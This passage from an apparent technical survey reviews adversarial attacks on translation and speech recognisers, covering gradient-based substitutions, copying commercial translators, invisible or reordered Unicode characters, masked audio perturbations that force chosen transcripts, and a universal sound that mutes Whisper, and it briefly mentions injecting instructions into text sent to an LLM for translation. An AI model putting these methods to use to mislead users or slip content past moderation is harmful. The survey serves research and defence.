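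One goal of these attacks was to remove a chosen word from the translation. For German, successful computed attacks changed 1.9 letters on average, while random editing needed 6.5 changes and about four times as many runs of the model. Replacing the word with another chosen word was much harder. The attack succeeded most often when the new word was the model's second choice, and less than a tenth as often when it was the hundredth.

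The examples show why it matters to check the altered source as well as the translation. Changing "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut" turned "therapist" into "psychopath", and a German reader could still guess the original word. However, the attack that turned "competition" into "throwaway" replaced "Wettbewerb" with "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", which is unreadable. The success measure covered only the translation, so it couldn't penalise this. The models were also weak before the attack. The translation of the unaltered sentence about the psychotherapist, who also makes violins, had "wizard maker" for "violin maker".

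### Seq2Sick: different outputs and chosen keywords

Seq2Sick, the method of Cheng and colleagues, adjusts all the word vectors together instead of choosing one substitution at a time. Write zₜ(y) for the score that the decoder gives word y at output position t, before it turns scores into probabilities, and sₜ for the word that was originally there. To get a wholly different output, the attack minimises

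Σₜ max( −ε, zₜ(sₜ) − highest zₜ(y) among other words y )

A term is positive while the original word has the highest score at its position, and negative once another word overtakes it. The floor of −ε stops the search from working further on a position once another word leads there by ε.

To force a set of keywords into the output, the attack minimises

Σₖ minₜ max( −ε, highest zₜ(y) among words y other than k − zₜ(k) )

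The sum runs over the keywords k. The minimum over t lets each keyword appear wherever it is easiest to place. Several keywords could be easiest to place at the same position, so the loss skips any position where a keyword already has the highest score.

Two penalties limit the changes to the source. If δᵢ is the displacement of word i's vector, the group penalty is Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖, the sum of the displacements' lengths. This penalty favours changing fewer words. Moving one word by a distance of 3 gives a penalty of 3, while moving nine words by 1 each gives 9. A penalty on squared lengths would be 9 in both cases. At each step, the algorithm shortens every displacement by a fixed amount and sets the shortest ones to zero, which returns most words to their original vectors.

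The other penalty is the distance from each moved vector to the nearest real word. After each gradient step, the algorithm replaces every vector with that of a real word.

Cheng and colleagues attacked a word-based recurrent model that translated English into German. They used 500 image captions averaging 11.5 words.

| Goal | Success | Words changed | BLEU between original and altered English |
|---|---|---|---|
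| A different word at every output position | 89.4% | 3.5 | 34.9 |
| One chosen keyword | 100% | 1.8 | 70.5 |
| Two chosen keywords | 91.0% | 4.0 | 30.3 |
| Three chosen keywords | 69.6% | 5.3 | 20.5 |

Forcing one keyword changed about a sixth of the caption, and forcing three changed almost half. A model should translate a sentence differently when almost half of it has changed, so the last row is weak evidence of a fault in the model.

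### Checking whether the source keeps its meaning

An attack's success can be meaningless even when the changes to the source are small. In one example, "A child is splashing in the water" became "A children is unionists in the water". The translation changed from "Ein Kind im Wasser" (a child in the water) to one beginning "Kinder sind in der Wasser" (children are in the water). The new German has a grammatical error, but it correctly reflects the change from one child to children. The attack counted as producing a wholly different output because the test compared the outputs position by position, and "Wasser" had moved from fourth place to fifth.

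In another example, the attack aimed to force "Hund sitzt" (dog sits) into the translation of a caption about two men jumping on a beach. It changed "wearing swim trunks jump" to "wearing dog Leon comes". "Hund" is the correct translation of "dog", so the attack partly succeeded by putting the English keyword into the source, which the method allows. The 100% success rate therefore shows that an attacker can steer the output by changing few words, but not that the model mistranslates its input.

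Cheng and colleagues checked quality in two ways, both in their headline-writing experiments. An automatic service labelled the sentiment of 500 news texts before and after the attack, and the label changed in only 2.2% of them. But sentiment is a very coarse measure of meaning, since "The train leaves at nine" and "The shop sells bread" could both count as neutral. The other check was perplexity, which is lower for more fluent text. On one news collection, it rose from 102 to 160 when the attack forced one keyword into the headline and to 352 when it forced two, so forcing the second keyword made the text much less natural.

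Michel and colleagues made a fairer comparison by measuring how much each attack changed the meaning of both the input and the translation. Each attack made three greedy substitutions. One could use any word, another could use only the ten words with the nearest vectors, and the third could use only misspellings made by swapping letters. For the French "Pourquoi faire cela ?" (Why do this?), the unrestricted attack replaced "Pourquoi" with "construisant" (building), the nearest-word attack with "interrogez" (interrogate), and the letter-swap attack with "Puorquoi". Only the letter swap keeps the question intact. Words with nearby vectors often occur in similar contexts, but they may not mean the same thing.

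The table gives their results for French to English. The source columns give the similarity between the original and altered French in chrF points, and the loss columns give the percentage by which the attack lowered the translation's chrF score.

| Substitution | Source, word-based recurrent model | Loss | Source, subword Transformer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 74.3 | 25.6 | 72.7 | 25.3 |
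| Ten nearest words | 77.6 | 15.2 | 76.5 | 18.6 |
| Letter swaps | 86.6 | 23.6 | 88.0 | 17.9 |

Unrestricted substitution did the most damage to the translation but also to the source. An attack meets the criterion S > 1 if source similarity and loss add up to more than 100. Across three languages and four models, letter swaps met it in all twelve cases, unrestricted substitution in one, and nearest-word substitution in none. In ten of the twelve cases, restricting substitution to nearby words reduced the damage to the translation by more than it reduced the damage to the source.

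Nearest-word substitutions also hurt Transformers more than recurrent models in every language. Letter swaps hurt word-based models more than subword models, because a word-based model replaces every unknown word, such as "Puorquoi", with the same marker, which discards its spelling. Letter swapping, the best of the three attacks, was a computed version of an ordinary typing error. It exploited a weakness that later models have largely overcome when the errors are random.

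### Fluent attacks

Misspellings are easy to notice and correct, so other researchers have looked for altered sentences that read naturally. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, minimise three quantities together:

log-probability of the correct translation + α · distance from the original + β · language-model loss

The first term, averaged over the tokens, makes the correct translation less likely. The distance term compares each new token with the one it replaces, using the angle between their vectors. The last term is high when a language model assigns the altered sentence a low probability, so reducing it favours fluent text.

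The distance term uses vectors from the language model rather than the translator because language models' vectors represent similarity of meaning better. A small extra layer is trained to convert one kind of vector to the other. The attack then alternates gradient steps with replacement by the nearest real token until the translation's BLEU score falls to 40% of its original value or 500 rounds have passed.

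Sadrizadeh and colleagues compared this attack with the nearest-word attack and with a version of Seq2Sick that they adapted to cause any error. They counted an attack as successful if it cut the BLEU score by about half or more. The table shows results for Marian, an English–French Transformer. The similarity scores come from a neural network that compares sentences, and a score of 1 means identical meaning.

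| Attack | Success | Similarity, all attempts | Similarity, successes only | Perplexity, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFool | 69.4% | 0.85 | 0.83 | 230 |
| Nearest words | 36.5% | 0.82 | 0.76 | 747 |
| Seq2Sick, adapted | 27.0% | 0.75 | 0.56 | 649 |

Averages over all attempts make the older attacks look better than they are. When Seq2Sick worked, it had usually changed the sentence badly. Seq2Sick was designed for choosing keywords, so the adaptation may have put it at a disadvantage, but the low similarity fits the examples from the original experiments.

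TransFool's sentences don't always keep their meaning either. A sentence about the US state most eager to join an experiment with 5,000 drivers began "The most eager is Oregon", and the attack changed "Oregon" to "Quebec". A correct translation must now say "Québec", but the reference still says "Oregon", so the score counts a correct word as an error. The model also made a real mistake by leaving out "The most eager is", and a single score can't separate the two effects.

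Sadrizadeh and colleagues tried to separate them by translating the French back into English with another model and comparing the result with the original input. On BLEURT, a trained score that is near 1 for a close match, the back-translations scored 0.81 for unaltered sentences and 0.73 for altered ones. The translator therefore handled altered sentences worse, but the drop is much smaller than a halved BLEU score suggests. The character-based chrF score also fell less than BLEU, by 23% on average compared with 57%. The back-translation test may miss some errors, since a word left untranslated in the French can return to English intact.

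Human raters gave the altered sentences 66 out of 100 for fluency and 68 for similarity to the originals, a score the rating guide described as roughly equivalent with some details different. For successful attacks, raters also judged the original human translation a better match for the altered English than the model's output. The attacks may not explain this preference, because people often prefer human translations of ordinary sentences too, and the survey did not include a comparison with unaltered ones.

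### Attacking a commercial system through a copy

Commercial translation services don't expose their gradients, but an attacker can use their translations to train a copy. Wallace and colleagues submitted about 4.5 million English sentences to Google, Bing and Systran and trained a model to imitate each one's German output. On a news test, the copies scored within 0.6 BLEU of the originals. The researchers estimated that the data for a copy could cost as little as $10.

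They then used gradients to attack the copies and tried the results on the real services. One attack tried to replace a word in the translation with its opposite. It was not allowed to insert the English for the target word, or a synonym, into the source, a rule meant to avoid the flaw in Seq2Sick's "dog" example.

| Service | Attacks that worked on the copy | Share of those that also worked on the service |
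|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23% |

Multiplying the columns gives the chance that an attack on a given sentence works on the real service, which is about 19% for Google, 10% for Bing and 18% for Systran. These rates are low for an attacker who cares about one sentence but high enough for one who can choose among many. Copying the service clearly helped, since attacks built on a model trained on ordinary public data worked on Google only 8.8% of the time, about half as often as those built on the copy.

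One of the examples is clearly a mistranslation, without the usual doubt about whether a change in the source's meaning explains the new output. The English said that it was over 100°F, and the attack changed this to 102°F. Google's German translation then gave the temperature as 22°C, but 102°F is about 39°C.

Wallace and colleagues also found universal perturbations, fixed phrases that caused errors when added to many different sentences. Adding one seven-word phrase made Systran's translations almost unrelated to its translations without the phrase, with a BLEU score of 5.5 between the two sets. Two random additions of the same length gave scores of 62.2 and 58.8, so the choice of words mattered far more than the extra length. Another phrase made Bing drop both the phrase and all the text after it in 76 of 100 tests. Readers would find such an omission hard to detect because the rest of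 the translation is correct. The researchers reported the problems to the companies, and the results describe the services as of April 2020.

TransFool also transfers between models. Sadrizadeh and colleagues computed gradients on Marian and attacked mBART50, a multilingual model, which they used only to check whether each altered sentence worked. With an average of 27 checks, the attack succeeded on 70% of English–French sentences. An earlier word-replacement attack needed 1,423 checks and succeeded on 56%. Sentences built against an English–German model also worked on English–French models about 61% of the time, again with some checks on the target model. The models translate into different languages, so the weakness probably lies in how they process the English.

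An attacker can also start with meaningless text. *Translate your gibberish* (2023) describes an automatic search for nonsense strings of Russian letters that DeepL, Google and Yandex turned into real English words. Wallace and colleagues found garbled English that Google translated into German as a threat to bomb the country. The usual criterion of preserving the source's meaning doesn't apply to these inputs, because they have none. The failure is closer to hallucination, since a reader of the output would have no reason to suspect that the source was gibberish.

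### Text that looks unchanged

Computers store text as numbered characters, and different sequences of characters can look the same on a screen. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, use this gap to alter what a translation system receives without altering what a person sees. They tested four kinds of change:

- Invisible characters take up no space on the screen. Inside a word, they can split it into unfamiliar pieces.
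- Look-alike letters come from another alphabet, such as a Cyrillic "а" in an English word. The model may treat the result as a rare or unknown word.
- Reordering characters tell the screen to display text in a different order from the one in which the computer stores it.
- Deletion characters hide other characters from view, but the model still processes both.

A word with a Cyrillic "а" is thus like a misspelling that readers cannot see. When Boucher and colleagues put this letter into "paypal", Google Translate's Russian output changed from "PayPal" to the word for "dad". In a more worrying example, which used reordering, the screen showed an instruction to send money to account 1234, but the stored digits were 4321, and the French translation named account 4321. The error came from the mismatch between the stored and displayed text. The model translated the stored text correctly, so a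 more accurate model would produce the same error.

The researchers used an English–French translation model from Facebook to search for damaging changes to 500 sentences. The search needed only the model's outputs. It tried a set of random changes, combined the most damaging ones and repeated this up to ten times, which took about seven minutes per sentence. Across translation and four other language tasks, one change could greatly reduce a model's performance, and three were enough to make most models useless. All eight systems tested, including commercial ones from Google and Microsoft, were vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of change. The test of commercial translation used only 20 sentences because of cost.

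These attacks come closest to the ideal of leaving the source text unchanged, at least for a person reading it on a screen. Automatic measures such as chrF can miss this because they compare stored characters, so they would count a look-alike letter as a difference even though no reader could see it. Deletion characters are less practical than the others because most programs don't copy deleted text, so the attacker has to send the stored characters directly to the system.

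The same tricks can slow a system down or hide text from it. Someone spreading incitement in a language that a platform's moderators don't speak could use them to spoil the machine translations the moderators rely on. *Fall of Giants* (2021), which tested invisible characters on commercial language services, notes that criminals had already used such characters in 2018 to get malicious links past Microsoft's email filters.

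### Translation by large language models

All these experiments attacked translation systems from 2023 or earlier, mostly specialised encoder-decoder models, so their success rates may not hold for current LLMs. The methods still apply to LLMs with downloadable weights, and an attacker could try to attack a closed LLM by computing the attack on a copy of it.

LLMs probably resist computed misspellings better than older models do, since GPT-3.5 coped well with random ones. But resistance to random errors may not carry over to computed ones, just as Whisper's resistance to noise didn't protect it from attacks. Strange characters may do less harm than they did in 2021, since many LLMs can break any character into smaller known units instead of replacing it with an unknown-word marker. Splitting characters this way doesn't help with reordered text, where the model correctly translates something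 other than what the user sees.

An attacker can also write an instruction into the text that an LLM is asked to translate, which none of these attacks did. Because the source text is part of the prompt, the model may follow the instruction instead of translating it. This attack needs no gradients or misspellings, and the source can be an ordinary sentence.

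## Computed attacks on speech recognisers

Unlike most changes to text, a slight shift in every sample of a recording leaves the spoken sentence intact. Anyone with a recogniser's parameters can compute shifts that make it output almost any chosen sentence, though making those shifts inaudible is harder.

### Searching for the quietest perturbation

Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a recurrent recogniser that uses CTC. For a recording x and a target sentence t, they wanted the quietest perturbation δ that makes the recogniser output t:

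minimise dB_x(δ) subject to transcript(x + δ) = t

Here dB_x(δ) is the relative level, which compares the perturbation's loudest sample with the recording's. This condition has no useful gradient, so they solved a smoother problem:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · CTC(x + δ, t) subject to dB_x(δ) ≤ τ

The CTC loss falls as the target sentence becomes more probable. The term ‖δ‖² is the perturbation's total energy, c sets how much the target matters relative to that energy, and τ limits the loudest sample. The energy term is included because a search that minimises the loudest sample directly often oscillates around a solution without settling.

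The search starts with a generous limit, τ, on the perturbation's loudness. Each time it finds a perturbation that produces the target, it lowers τ and continues from there, until it can find no solution. The result may not be the quietest perturbation that works. The CTC loss reaches zero only when the target has a probability of 1, but the recogniser outputs the target well before that point, so some of the perturbation may only make the recogniser more certain.

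The attack reached every target, with perturbations averaging −31 dB relative to the recording. At that level, the loudest sample of the perturbation was about 2.8% as large as the loudest sample of the recording. The 95% interval ran from −15 dB (18% of the peak) to −45 dB (0.6%). Each perturbation took about an hour to compute on one graphics card, or a few minutes each when the card processed ten at once. An attacker could therefore prepare a video before uploading it but could not alter live speech this way.

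### A loss that stops once a letter wins

Minimising the CTC loss also uses part of the perturbation on letters that are already correct. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a target "ABCD" when the recogniser already outputs "ABCX". Only the X has to change, but making the A more certain also lowers the loss.

Their remedy is a margin loss. If the recogniser gives label j the probability y(j) at some frame, and the target label there is k, the loss for that frame is

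ℓ = max( highest y(j) among labels j other than k − y(k), 0 )

This reaches zero once the target label scores higher than every other label. The formula printed in the paper subtracts in the opposite order, which would make the loss zero while another label still scored higher, but the paper's description fits the version given here. Suppose the four target letters have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and X has 0.6 in the last position. The losses are 0, 0, 0 and 0.3, so the gradient comes only from the last letter, D, and vanishes when D becomes more probable than X.

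A margin loss needs a target label for every frame, whereas the CTC loss adds up the probabilities of all possible alignments. The attack therefore has two steps. The first uses the CTC loss to find a perturbation that works, and records the most probable label at each frame. The second holds that alignment fixed and continues with the margin loss, which allows the perturbation to shrink. Each frame also has its own weight c, because a single weight large enough to produce the hardest letter would be too large for the rest.

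The margin loss lowered the average perturbation level to −38 dB, but only for greedy decoding, since beam search may still output a different text. The next table compares this result with those for the other goals Carlini and Wagner tried.

| Goal | Average level of the perturbation | Share of the recording's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen sentence, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Chosen sentence, margin loss, greedy decoding only | −38 dB | 1.3% |
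| Text at 50 characters a second | −18 dB | 13% |
| Chosen sentence from classical music | −20 dB | 10% |
| Silence | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

Silence was much easier to force than a sentence, because the attacker only has to make the blank or the space score highest at every frame and doesn't have to create any sounds. The ease of suppressing sounds also helps explain why longer recordings were easier to turn into a given sentence. A long recording contains many sounds, so the attacker can keep those that fit and suppress the rest. Music contains no speech sounds to reuse, and the search needed more steps and a louder perturbation.

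Silence may also be the more useful goal for some attackers. Olivier and Raj point out that a platform may use a recogniser to find hateful speech in uploads, and that an attack that only ruins the transcript would get such speech past the filter.

Faint random noise can disrupt the quietest perturbations. When Carlini and Wagner added noise too weak to affect the recognition of ordinary speech, the recogniser no longer transcribed their adversarial clips as the target phrase. They could make the attack work despite noise at −30 dB, but the perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder.

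### Why quiet noise can still be audible

A limit on the perturbation's loudest sample is the same throughout a recording. Suppose the recording peaks at 10,000 and the perturbation at 280, or 2.8% of the recording's peak. Speech may mask the perturbation completely during a loud vowel, but in a pause where the room noise is only about 30, a perturbation of 280 is more than nine times as large as the noise, and a listener may notice a hiss.

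Whether one sound hides another also depends on their frequencies. A strong tone at 1,000 hertz can hide a weaker one at 1,100 hertz but leave an equally weak one at 4,000 hertz audible. MP3 compression uses this effect to discard sounds that listeners would not miss. An attacker can use the same effect to decide where to add sounds.

To calculate the masking threshold, Qin and colleagues cut the recording into short overlapping windows and measure the energy at each frequency. They then pick out the maskers, which are peaks that are audible in a quiet room and are the loudest sounds in their narrow frequency bands. Each masker raises the threshold at nearby frequencies, so they add the contributions of all the maskers to the threshold of hearing in silence to get the threshold θ(k) at each frequency k.

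### Keeping the perturbation below the threshold

Let p(k) be the level of the perturbation at frequency k in a given window. Qin and colleagues minimise

ℓ(x + δ, t) + α · average over k of max( p(k) − θ(k), 0 )

where ℓ is low when the recogniser outputs the target sentence. The second term is zero wherever the perturbation stays below the threshold, so a strong perturbation under a loud vowel costs nothing and a weak one in a pause may cost a lot.

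The researchers found it difficult to minimise both terms from the start, because the search had to push a large perturbation below the threshold while also fooling the recogniser. They therefore began with a search like Carlini and Wagner's, which produces a perturbation with a small peak, then removed the limit on the peak and introduced the masking term. The program raises α when the recogniser outputs the target, which makes the perturbation less audible, and lowers it when the attack fails.

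An attack on Lingvo, a speech recogniser with a decoder, made it output the exact target sentence for all 1,000 clips. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered clips without error.

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, took masking thresholds from MP3 compression. They multiplied the gradient at each moment and frequency by a factor that depends on how much more the sound can change before it reaches the threshold. When it can change no more, the factor is zero and the attack makes no further change there.

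The researchers attacked Kaldi, a widely used toolkit in which a neural network estimates the probabilities of short speech sounds and a separate search finds the most likely words. A sentence can be spoken at many speeds, so they first searched for the timing at which the sounds of the attacker's sentence best fit the recording. They also let the perturbation exceed the threshold by a set allowance. The table shows how this allowance affected the attack on speech after 500 steps. The word error rate (WER) here compares the output with the attacker's sentence, so a lower rate means a more successful attack.

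| Allowance above the threshold | WER against the attacker's sentence | Average audible excess |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold used | 2.1% | 10.1 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB |

Hiding the perturbation better made the attack less reliable. Choosing the timing well improved both concealment and reliability. At an allowance of 20 dB, it cut the WER from 64.3% to 36.4% and the audible excess from 7.0 to 5.5 dB. More computing, up to 5,000 steps, also helped. The attack then produced the exact sentence in 98 of 100 speech clips at an allowance of 40 dB, and in at least 91 of 100 at every setting tested. Even an allowance of zero did not keep the whole perturbation below the threshold, because a change at one frequency also affects neighbouring frequencies.

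The results also confirm that the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is a poor guide to audibility. Successful clips had an average SNR of 21.8 dB with an allowance of 20 dB and 19.4 dB with the stricter allowance of zero. The zero-allowance clips were therefore noisier by SNR, yet listeners rated them slightly higher, though not significantly so in statistical terms. Comparisons of music and speech also support this conclusion. Carlini and Wagner needed louder perturbations in music than in speech, but Schönherr and colleagues found that music hid perturbations better, with an audible excess of 3.4 dB compared with 5.5 dB for speech at the same allowance.

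A calculated threshold is only an estimate of what people can hear, so some later attacks leave a safety margin. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025), which attacks programs that remove noise from speech, sets its limit 12 to 16 dB below the threshold. It also accounts for masking in time, in which a loud sound hides quieter sounds just before and after it.

### What listeners noticed

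Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 non-native English speakers to listen through headphones in a soundproof room and type what they heard. The listeners' transcripts had a WER of 12.59% for the original clips and 12.61% for the altered ones, and nobody typed the hidden sentence. When the researchers played the perturbation alone, nobody recognised it as speech, so the attack doesn't work by adding a faint voice that a person could hear by listening closely.

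This test shows that the speech remained intelligible, but not that the perturbation was inaudible. In a second test, 27 listeners rated altered clips next to the original on a scale of 0 to 100. They nearly always gave the original 100 and usually rated the altered clips lower. Clips made with masking scored significantly higher than clips made without it. For one recording of birdsong, the clips made with masking often scored above 80.

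Qin and colleagues compared their masked attack with Carlini and Wagner's in three tests. The first and third are described earlier, in the comparison of audio with images. In the second, listeners judged which of two clips sounded more natural.

| Test | Original | Masked attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Listeners preferred the original to this clip | – | 66% | 82% |
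| Listeners judged the clip identical to the original | 85% | 76% | 24% |

If the perturbation were inaudible, listeners in the second test would choose the original half the time. Their score of 66% is consistent with hearing a difference in about 32% of the comparisons and guessing in the rest. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, the same calculation gives 64% of comparisons. Masking therefore roughly halved how often people could detect the perturbation.

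The conditions favoured the listeners, who wore headphones, could replay each clip, and improved by about 3% in the second half of the test from judging 20 comparisons in a row. The first test is the most realistic because the victim of an attack would normally have no original for comparison. In that test, masked clips did not differ significantly from originals. These results apply to sound files sent directly to the recogniser. Protopopov (2026) notes in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* that attacks that must survive playback through a loudspeaker are typically still audible.

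### Whisper under random and computed noise

Olivier and Raj found that Whisper's resistance to ordinary noise does not protect any size of the model from attack. Their untargeted attack raises the loss of the correct transcript in many small steps while keeping the SNR above a fixed minimum. The next table gives the WER, in per cent, for the multilingual versions. The white noise had the same power as the speech, and the computed noise had one ten-thousandth of that power.

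| Version | Parameters | Clean | White noise | Computed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 million | 5.8 | 93.2 | 96.1 |
| Base | 74 million | 3.4 | 77.9 | 80.4 |
| Small | 244 million | 2.0 | 52.0 | 61.5 |
| Medium | 769 million | 1.5 | 36.5 | 38.9 |
| Large | 1.55 billion | 1.6 | 32.6 | 34.1 |

The last two columns are close in every row, which means that for each version, computed noise did about as much damage as random noise with 10,000 times the power, or 100 times the amplitude. This amplitude ratio is the same order of magnitude as the factor of 280 that a flat decision boundary predicts for a five-second clip. Larger versions made fewer errors under both kinds of noise, but computed noise was still more damaging than random noise of equal power.

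A second experiment, in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026), compared random and computed noise with the same maximum change per sample. It used 1,000 audiobook clips to test the base version of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, a CTC recogniser. The table again gives WER in per cent.

| Largest change, as a share of the peak | Whisper, random | Whisper, computed | wav2vec 2.0, random | wav2vec 2.0, computed |
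|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 5.2 | 38.5 | 3.9 | 10.1 |
| 0.5% | 5.5 | 76.8 | 4.0 | 17.4 |
| 2% | 6.1 | 95.5 | 5.2 | 34.1 |

Random noise hardly affected recognition at any of these sizes. The computed noise did not sound much worse than random noise, according to PESQ, the program that predicts listeners' ratings. At a limit of 0.5%, the Whisper clips scored 2.97 with random noise and 2.85 with computed noise, compared with 4.64 for unaltered audio. At 0.1%, the clips with computed noise scored 4.12, but Whisper got more than a third of the words wrong.

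Whisper did far worse than wav2vec 2.0 in this test, perhaps partly because one wrong token from its decoder affects all those after it. But the attack on wav2vec 2.0 maximised the CTC loss, which was a poor predictor of word errors in the Houdini experiments, so wav2vec 2.0's lower figures could be due as much to a weaker attack as to a more robust model.

### Forcing Whisper to write a chosen sentence

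For targeted attacks, Olivier and Raj adapted Carlini and Wagner's method to try to make Whisper output a sentence telling a voice assistant to open a malicious website. The standard method had trouble, mostly with the first token. This token is probably harder because the perturbation alone must outweigh the evidence of the real speech. For later tokens, the target's earlier tokens help, since a decoder trained on ordinary text assigns higher probability to a plausible continuation. Giving the first token more weight in the loss made the attack work.

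Each version of Whisper was tested on the same 17 clips. The table shows how many clips produced the exact sentence and how quiet the perturbation was. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation.

| Version | English-only: successes | SNR | Multilingual: successes | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16 of 17 | 41.3 dB | 14 of 17 | 36.6 dB |
| Base | 17 of 17 | 38.7 dB | 13 of 17 | 35.1 dB |
| Small | 14 of 17 | 40.0 dB | 9 of 17 | 32.0 dB |
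| Medium | 13 of 17 | 40.5 dB | 11 of 17 | 29.5 dB |
| Large | – | – | 14 of 17 | 26.6 dB |

Across the four sizes that exist in both forms, the attack succeeded in 60 of 68 attempts on the English-only versions and 47 of 68 on the multilingual ones. Olivier and Raj suggest that multilingual training may make targeted attacks harder. The louder perturbations support this, but 17 clips are too few to compare individual versions reliably. A failed attack may also mean only that the search stopped too early.

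Multilingual training creates another weakness. Multilingual Whisper identifies a clip's language before transcribing it, unless the user has specified the language. This step is ordinary classification, with one label per clip, so an attacker doesn't have to control a whole sentence. Olivier and Raj made the medium version misidentify the language with perturbations at an SNR of 45 dB, while forcing a chosen sentence on the same version required an average SNR of 29.5 dB.

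The wrong language label raised the WER above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which had little training data. The WER could reach 75% or more for Czech, Danish and Indonesian, and it rose by 16 to 60 percentage points for English and Italian. In the languages with the least data, the output was mostly a meaningless mixture of the true language and the false one. Setting the language by hand would avoid this attack, because Whisper would then skip the identification step.

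### Attacks on more recent recognisers

*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) attacked larger and newer models with full access to their parameters. The noise had about one five-hundredth of the speech's power, an SNR of 27 dB. The margin loss used on image classifiers has no direct equivalent here because the length of a transcript can change, so the attack maximised each model's training loss instead. The table gives the WER in per cent before and after the attack.

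| Model | Polish | Portuguese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 15.3 → 118.1 | 22.2 → 147.9 | 38.4 → 164.2 |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 13.4 → 128.0 | 16.9 → 158.6 | 37.2 → 158.4 |
| wav2vec 2.0 XLSR | 18.8 → 102.0 | 30.0 → 117.2 | 35.0 → 124.9 |
| MMS | 12.9 → 104.7 | 19.8 → 171.0 | 34.1 → 136.4 |

Every model failed completely, including wav2vec 2.0 XLSR and Meta's MMS, the two that use CTC. The errors went well beyond misspellings, with between 55% and 89% of characters wrong, compared with 12% in the strongest Houdini attack of 2017. Ordinary noise had a much smaller effect. Babble with about 16 times the power of the attack raised the WER of a version of Whisper medium fine-tuned on Polish from 9.6% to only 12.9%.

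This attack doesn't use masking, so its noise is a steady, faint hiss that may be audible in pauses. Nafez and colleagues used programs rather than listeners to judge audibility. One program predicted that the speech would remain almost perfectly intelligible, while another, PESQ, rated the sound quality a middling 3.0.

Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, tested recognisers released in 2025 and 2026, several of them built on large language models (LLMs). Their attack doesn't use the recogniser it is meant to fool. It takes several public speech encoders, networks that turn audio into vectors, and minimises

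Σ similarity( f(x), f(x + δ) ) + masking penalty + size penalty

where f(x) stands for an encoder's vectors for the original speech and the sum runs over the encoders. The aim is to make altered speech look as different as possible from the original inside these networks, without choosing any particular wrong output. The table shows the WER in per cent on English speech from one speaker. The random noise was slightly louder than the computed noise, with an SNR of 15.2 dB against 16.3 dB.

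| Recogniser | Clean | Random noise | Computed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | 2.4 | 2.6 | 27.4 |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 2.2 | 2.7 | 63.6 |
| FireRed-ASR | 2.0 | 2.9 | 33.5 |
| Fun-ASR | 1.9 | 2.5 | 43.7 |
| iFlytek | 3.6 | 3.8 | 49.6 |
| Doubao | 3.5 | 3.7 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini-transcribe | 2.2 | 6.7 | 46.1 |

Random noise at this level hardly affects most of these recognisers, but computed noise raises their error rates roughly six- to thirtyfold. This matches the pattern in the earlier results for Whisper. The damage also varies with the language. On Chinese speech, the attack raised Doubao's error rate to only 6.3%, but GPT-4o-mini-transcribe's to 60.1%.

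The perturbation was plainly audible despite the penalty for exceeding the masking threshold. Such a penalty makes noise less audible only to the extent that the attacker gives it priority over the damage. Twenty listeners rated the sound quality at 3.0 out of 5, and Zhang and colleagues compare the noise to that of a café or a street. They say they wanted to keep the recording usable, not to hide the noise. They succeeded, since listeners gave the altered clips 4.3 out of 5 for how well the words matched the original.

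Measurements from HuBERT, one of the public encoders, help explain why computed noise does much more harm than random noise. The vectors for clean and altered speech had a similarity of 0.88 in the first layer and 0.08 in the last, where 1 means the same direction, so the layers greatly amplified a small difference.

The researchers also shifted the perturbation in time so that it no longer lined up with the speech they had computed it for. The WER of a HuBERT-based recogniser fell from 193% to 14%, close to the 10% that random noise of equal energy caused. Most of the harm therefore came from the perturbation's alignment with the speech rather than from the added sound itself.

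Neither Nafez and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tried to force a chosen sentence, so their results are little evidence of how well the newest recognisers resist targeted attacks. The figures for the 2025 and 2026 systems also come from attacks made without access to those systems. Qwen3-ASR, VibeVoice-ASR, FireRed-ASR and Fun-ASR have downloadable weights, so an attacker could compute gradients on them directly and would probably do more damage with quieter noise.

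## Whether an audio attack works on other recordings, models and rooms

The most precise audio attacks alter one recording to fool one model, and the attacker feeds the altered file directly into it. In practice, an attacker may need to disrupt speech that nobody has spoken yet, fool a recogniser whose parameters are secret, or play the sound through a loudspeaker in a room. An attack that can do one of these may fail at the others. For example, a single short sound can make one version of Whisper output no transcript for almost any recording, yet have no effect on the next larger version.

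### One sound for almost any recording

An attacker can reuse a universal perturbation across recordings instead of computing a new one for each clip. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) computed a 0.64-second sound that the attacker adds before the speech instead of over it. This usually makes Whisper return an empty transcript.

The attack exploits the marker that ends a transcript. Whisper's decoder gives this marker a probability at every step, as it does any other token, and the software stops when the decoder picks it. If the marker comes first, the transcript is empty. An attacker who wants a particular sentence has to control every token, but here only the first one matters, and it is the same for every recording. Raina and colleagues therefore searched for the sound a that maximises

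Π P(y₁ = end | a followed by xⱼ)

where the product runs over a set of training recordings xⱼ. A CTC recogniser has no end marker and labels every frame, so a sound at the start would probably achieve much less.

The table shows the percentage of clips for which the multilingual versions of Whisper produced no text. Each version had its own attack sound, computed on English audiobooks.

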